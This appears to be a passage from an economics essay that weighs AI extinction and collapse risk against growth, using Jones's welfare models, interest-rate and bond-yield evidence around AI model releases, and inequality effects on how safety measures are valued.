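Charles Jones makes the clearest case that AI disasters would come in rich futures. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he argues that the chances of large gains and of extinction are correlated, because an AI powerful enough to transform living standards is also the kind most likely to be dangerous. He assumes this in his models and offers no data for it. He uses the models to work out how much risk a society should accept if the assumption is true.

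In Jones's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. He calls his risk figures "completely made up". On these assumptions, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, up from six today. With a gamma of 1, that takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches one in three. With a gamma of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, society should not start using it.

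A second model asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for a permanent gain. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest acceptable risk:

| Gamma | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
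| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At a gamma of 2 or more, extra consumption soon adds little welfare, so even unlimited wealth justifies only a small gamble. Longer lives justify a much larger gamble because they directly offset the risk of death.

Jones's correlation matters least for the disaster he studies, because the welfare value of a year of life barely changes as people get richer. The welfare value of avoiding a given percentage loss of consumption falls by two-thirds if consumption triples.

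The correlation also affects measures that make AI safer differently from measures that stop it, because stopping AI gives up the growth too. In the example with four outcomes, everyone would have 1.5 if nobody built powerful AI. At a gamma of 2, not building it is better only if the chance of the severe disaster exceeds 20 percent. If the disaster were extinction, the threshold would be 5 percent, using the welfare function 7 − 1/c. With the mild disaster, stopping AI would never be worthwhile, since even the victims would have more than 1.5.

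Faster growth does not necessarily mean more total risk. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell on a "time of perils", in which humanity is advanced enough to face high risks but too poor to spend enough on reducing them. They suggest that faster growth might get humanity through this period sooner. In that case, a slowly growing future could face more total risk, and prevention would be more like insurance.

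Jones (2025) calculates how much to spend on safety if AI arrives anyway. The baseline assumption is a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The rest of an average American's life is valued at 10 million dollars, or about 180 years' consumption. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, falling to 8.3 percent if either the risk or the value of life is half as large.

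These results hold even if the welfare of future generations is given no weight, but they do little to show whether rich futures are more dangerous. The model allows AI to make income grow quickly, while the calculation uses today's value of life. Jones considers this cautious because growth would raise that value. Measured in welfare, though, the value would barely rise, so a correlation between income and AI disasters would hardly change the recommended spending.

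### What long-term interest rates can reveal

Investors have a financial reason to think about both growth and disaster. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, applied the standard theory to AI. Expected growth and fear of extinction both raise the risk-free rate, so either should raise long-term real interest rates.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in an earlier post that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either powerful AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded that March, still covered why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not showing up in interest rates.

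Fear of a survivable disaster lowers rates instead, and the example with four outcomes shows how much this matters. With no time preference, a bond that pays one unit in 30 years would have these yields:

| What investors believe | Real yield per year |
|---|---|
| No powerful AI | 2.7% |
| 50% chance of AI, no disaster | 4.4% |
| 50% chance of AI, 10% of those cases end in extinction | 4.4% |
| 50% chance of AI, 10% of those cases end in the mild disaster | 4.3% |
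| 50% chance of AI, 10% of those cases end in the severe disaster | 2.5% |

Investors who think AI will never arrive would accept almost the same yield as investors who see an even chance of a tripling but also fear a severe disaster. Low rates are therefore weak evidence against powerful AI if investors fear a collapse they would survive. High rates could reflect expectations of either growth or extinction.

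Chow and his colleagues also tested the growth part of their theory and found that, across countries, medium-term real interest rates were higher where people expected faster growth and where faster growth followed. Earlier studies that used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation had found a modest or even negative relationship between interest rates and growth. No comparable test exists for the extinction part, since no country has a history of extinction.

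Even the link between growth and interest rates depends on what kind of growth AI brings. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) replies that economic growth is not a single thing. If AI mostly made existing goods cheaper, people would soon have enough of them, and an extra euro would lose value quickly. If it created new goods, an extra euro could keep more of its value, and interest rates need not rise as much. A disaster in that rich future would then do more harm than the example suggests, because the lost consumption would be worth more.

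### Bond yields after new AI models

Bond yields around AI model releases provide a different kind of evidence. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. The July 2026 revision reports that yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates and stayed lower for about six weeks, with an average fall of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds.

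To check whether chance could explain this, they compared the result with those for 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. In the 15 trading days before and after a release, a result this strong would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. For 30 days on each side, the figure was 13 percent, too high to rule out chance.

They then sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier, with no clear effect around the 13 where it moved later. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because the forecast probability of human-level AI by 2040 rose slightly even around those 13 releases.

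If investors had mainly expected faster growth for everyone, yields should have risen. To explain the observed change in yields under the standard theory, with a gamma of 2, each release would have to lower expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or 1.47 points across all 30 releases. Alternatively, each would have to lower the yearly probability of extinction, or of a world with unlimited consumption, by 0.098 points. Andrews and Farboodi consider these figures surprisingly large and the model behind them very restrictive.

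Changing fears of extinction cannot be the whole explanation. Extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked government bonds equally worthless, so a change in its perceived likelihood should not affect the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, that ratio moved for bonds with maturities of nine years or more.

A growing fear of a survivable collapse would also lower yields. At a gamma of 2, the ten-year yield would fall by 0.1 percentage points if the chance that consumption will have halved in ten years rose by only about a third of a percentage point. Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty about consumption played little role, but their calculation assumes a bell curve, which leaves out most of the effect of rare disasters. Their result therefore doesn't rule out fear of a survivable collapse, the explanation that would best support the insurance view.

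Other explanations don't involve a disaster. According to The Two Cents' newsletter post *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 percentage points within three days around 17 AI releases and by 0.09 points over fifteen days. The post attributes this to public finances. Half a point of extra growth a year would hold US government debt to about 124 percent of GDP in 2055 instead of 172 percent, making it safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this explanation in the price of insurance against a US default, which hardly moved around the releases.

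The economist Daniel Björkegren separated model releases by whether the company published the model's weights, its internal parameters. Andrews and Farboodi report that he found yields fell around releases with private weights but rose around releases with public weights. Fear of a disaster doesn't obviously predict that pattern, since anyone can remove the safeguards from a model with public weights.

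### When AI makes most households poorer

Yields could also fall because investors expect AI to enrich only some people. Caleb Maresca of New York University modelled an economy in which AI automates most human labour. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, but the risk-free rate falls to near zero and the premium on shares rises from 6 to more than 20 percent. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI shifts wealth to people who own risky assets, while the households whose savings determine the price of safe bonds may consume less.

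This result depends on how the model describes competition for wealth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that households with more wealth when AI arrives will control more of the automated labour. In that model, interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent before AI arrives, compared with about 3 percent otherwise. Maresca's two models therefore make opposite predictions about interest rates, although AI shifts income towards the wealthy in both.

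*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), by Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, applies the idea of unequal gains to share prices. In the paper, a sudden advance in AI raises total consumption by 50 percent but halves the typical investor's share of it, so the investor's consumption falls by 25 percent. The advance also raises AI companies' share of all dividends from 15 to 32 percent. AI shares therefore pay out most when their owners are poorer, so investors accept a high price for them. Investors still cannot protect themselves fully, because much of the gain goes to founders and to companies that ordinary investors cannot buy into.

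In the model, with a 1 percent yearly chance of such an advance and a gamma of 4, AI shares cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend, compared with 13.3 times for other shares. If a fifth of the advances led to extinction, after which the shares would pay nothing, the figures would be 20.5 for AI shares and 12.0 for other shares.

Chen compares this with the technology-heavy Nasdaq index, which has gained about 50 percent more than the S&P 500 since 2015. That fits the model, but the gap could also come from ordinary expectations of higher profits, and Chen accepts that earnings growth explains part of it. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear reaction in the S&P 500 or in the chip maker Nvidia's shares around their 30 release dates. Share prices therefore don't yet show whether investors see AI as a threat to their own incomes.

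AI agents generated most of Chen's paper from his specification. He says that one of its three propositions, about whether households would block AI development, is incorrect as written, but the price ratios don't depend on it.

Both governments calculate betas from national totals, which can rise while most households' consumption falls. Suppose total consumption and GDP are 50 percent higher in a future with powerful AI than in one without it, while most households consume 25 percent less. A measure whose benefits are also 50 percent larger in that future has a beta of 1 against the total, but about −1.4 against the consumption of most households. The French formula gives a discount rate of 3.2 percent for the first beta and −1.6 percent for the second, and the Dutch formula gives 2.8 and −3.9 percent.

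Suppose total consumption is 50% higher in one future than in another, but most households consume 25% less. At a gamma of 2, an analyst who looks only at the total would value an extra euro in the first future at 0.44 euros in the second. For most households, the right figure is 1.78 euros, four times as much.

The risk adjustment in the example with four outcomes can change sign for the same reason. Suppose AI triples average consumption to 3, but nine tenths of people end up with 1.125, a quarter less than the 1.5 they would have without AI. A disaster then halves everyone's consumption. Each unit that prevention saves is worth 0.75 certain units if we value it using average consumption, but a unit saved for one of the poorer households is worth 2.1 certain units to that household.

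The higher figure applies only to the part of the benefit that reaches these households. If the remaining tenth of people receive everything else, they would get two thirds of the consumption that prevention saves, and an extra unit adds almost nothing to the welfare of people that rich. Averaged over everyone, each unit saved is worth 0.78 of a certain unit shared equally, about the same as in the calculation based on the average. Unequal gains therefore strengthen the insurance argument mainly for measures that protect what poorer households rely on, such as public hospitals or basic electricity supply.

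Taxes could also change the result. In Chen's model, if the typical household had 70 percent of all consumption beforehand, its consumption would fall by 25 percent without transfers. If the government taxed 30 percent of the AI owners' consumption and gave the proceeds to the household, losing 15 percent of them to waste, the household would be about 10 percent better off than before. A measure whose benefits grow in that future would then no longer insure the household.
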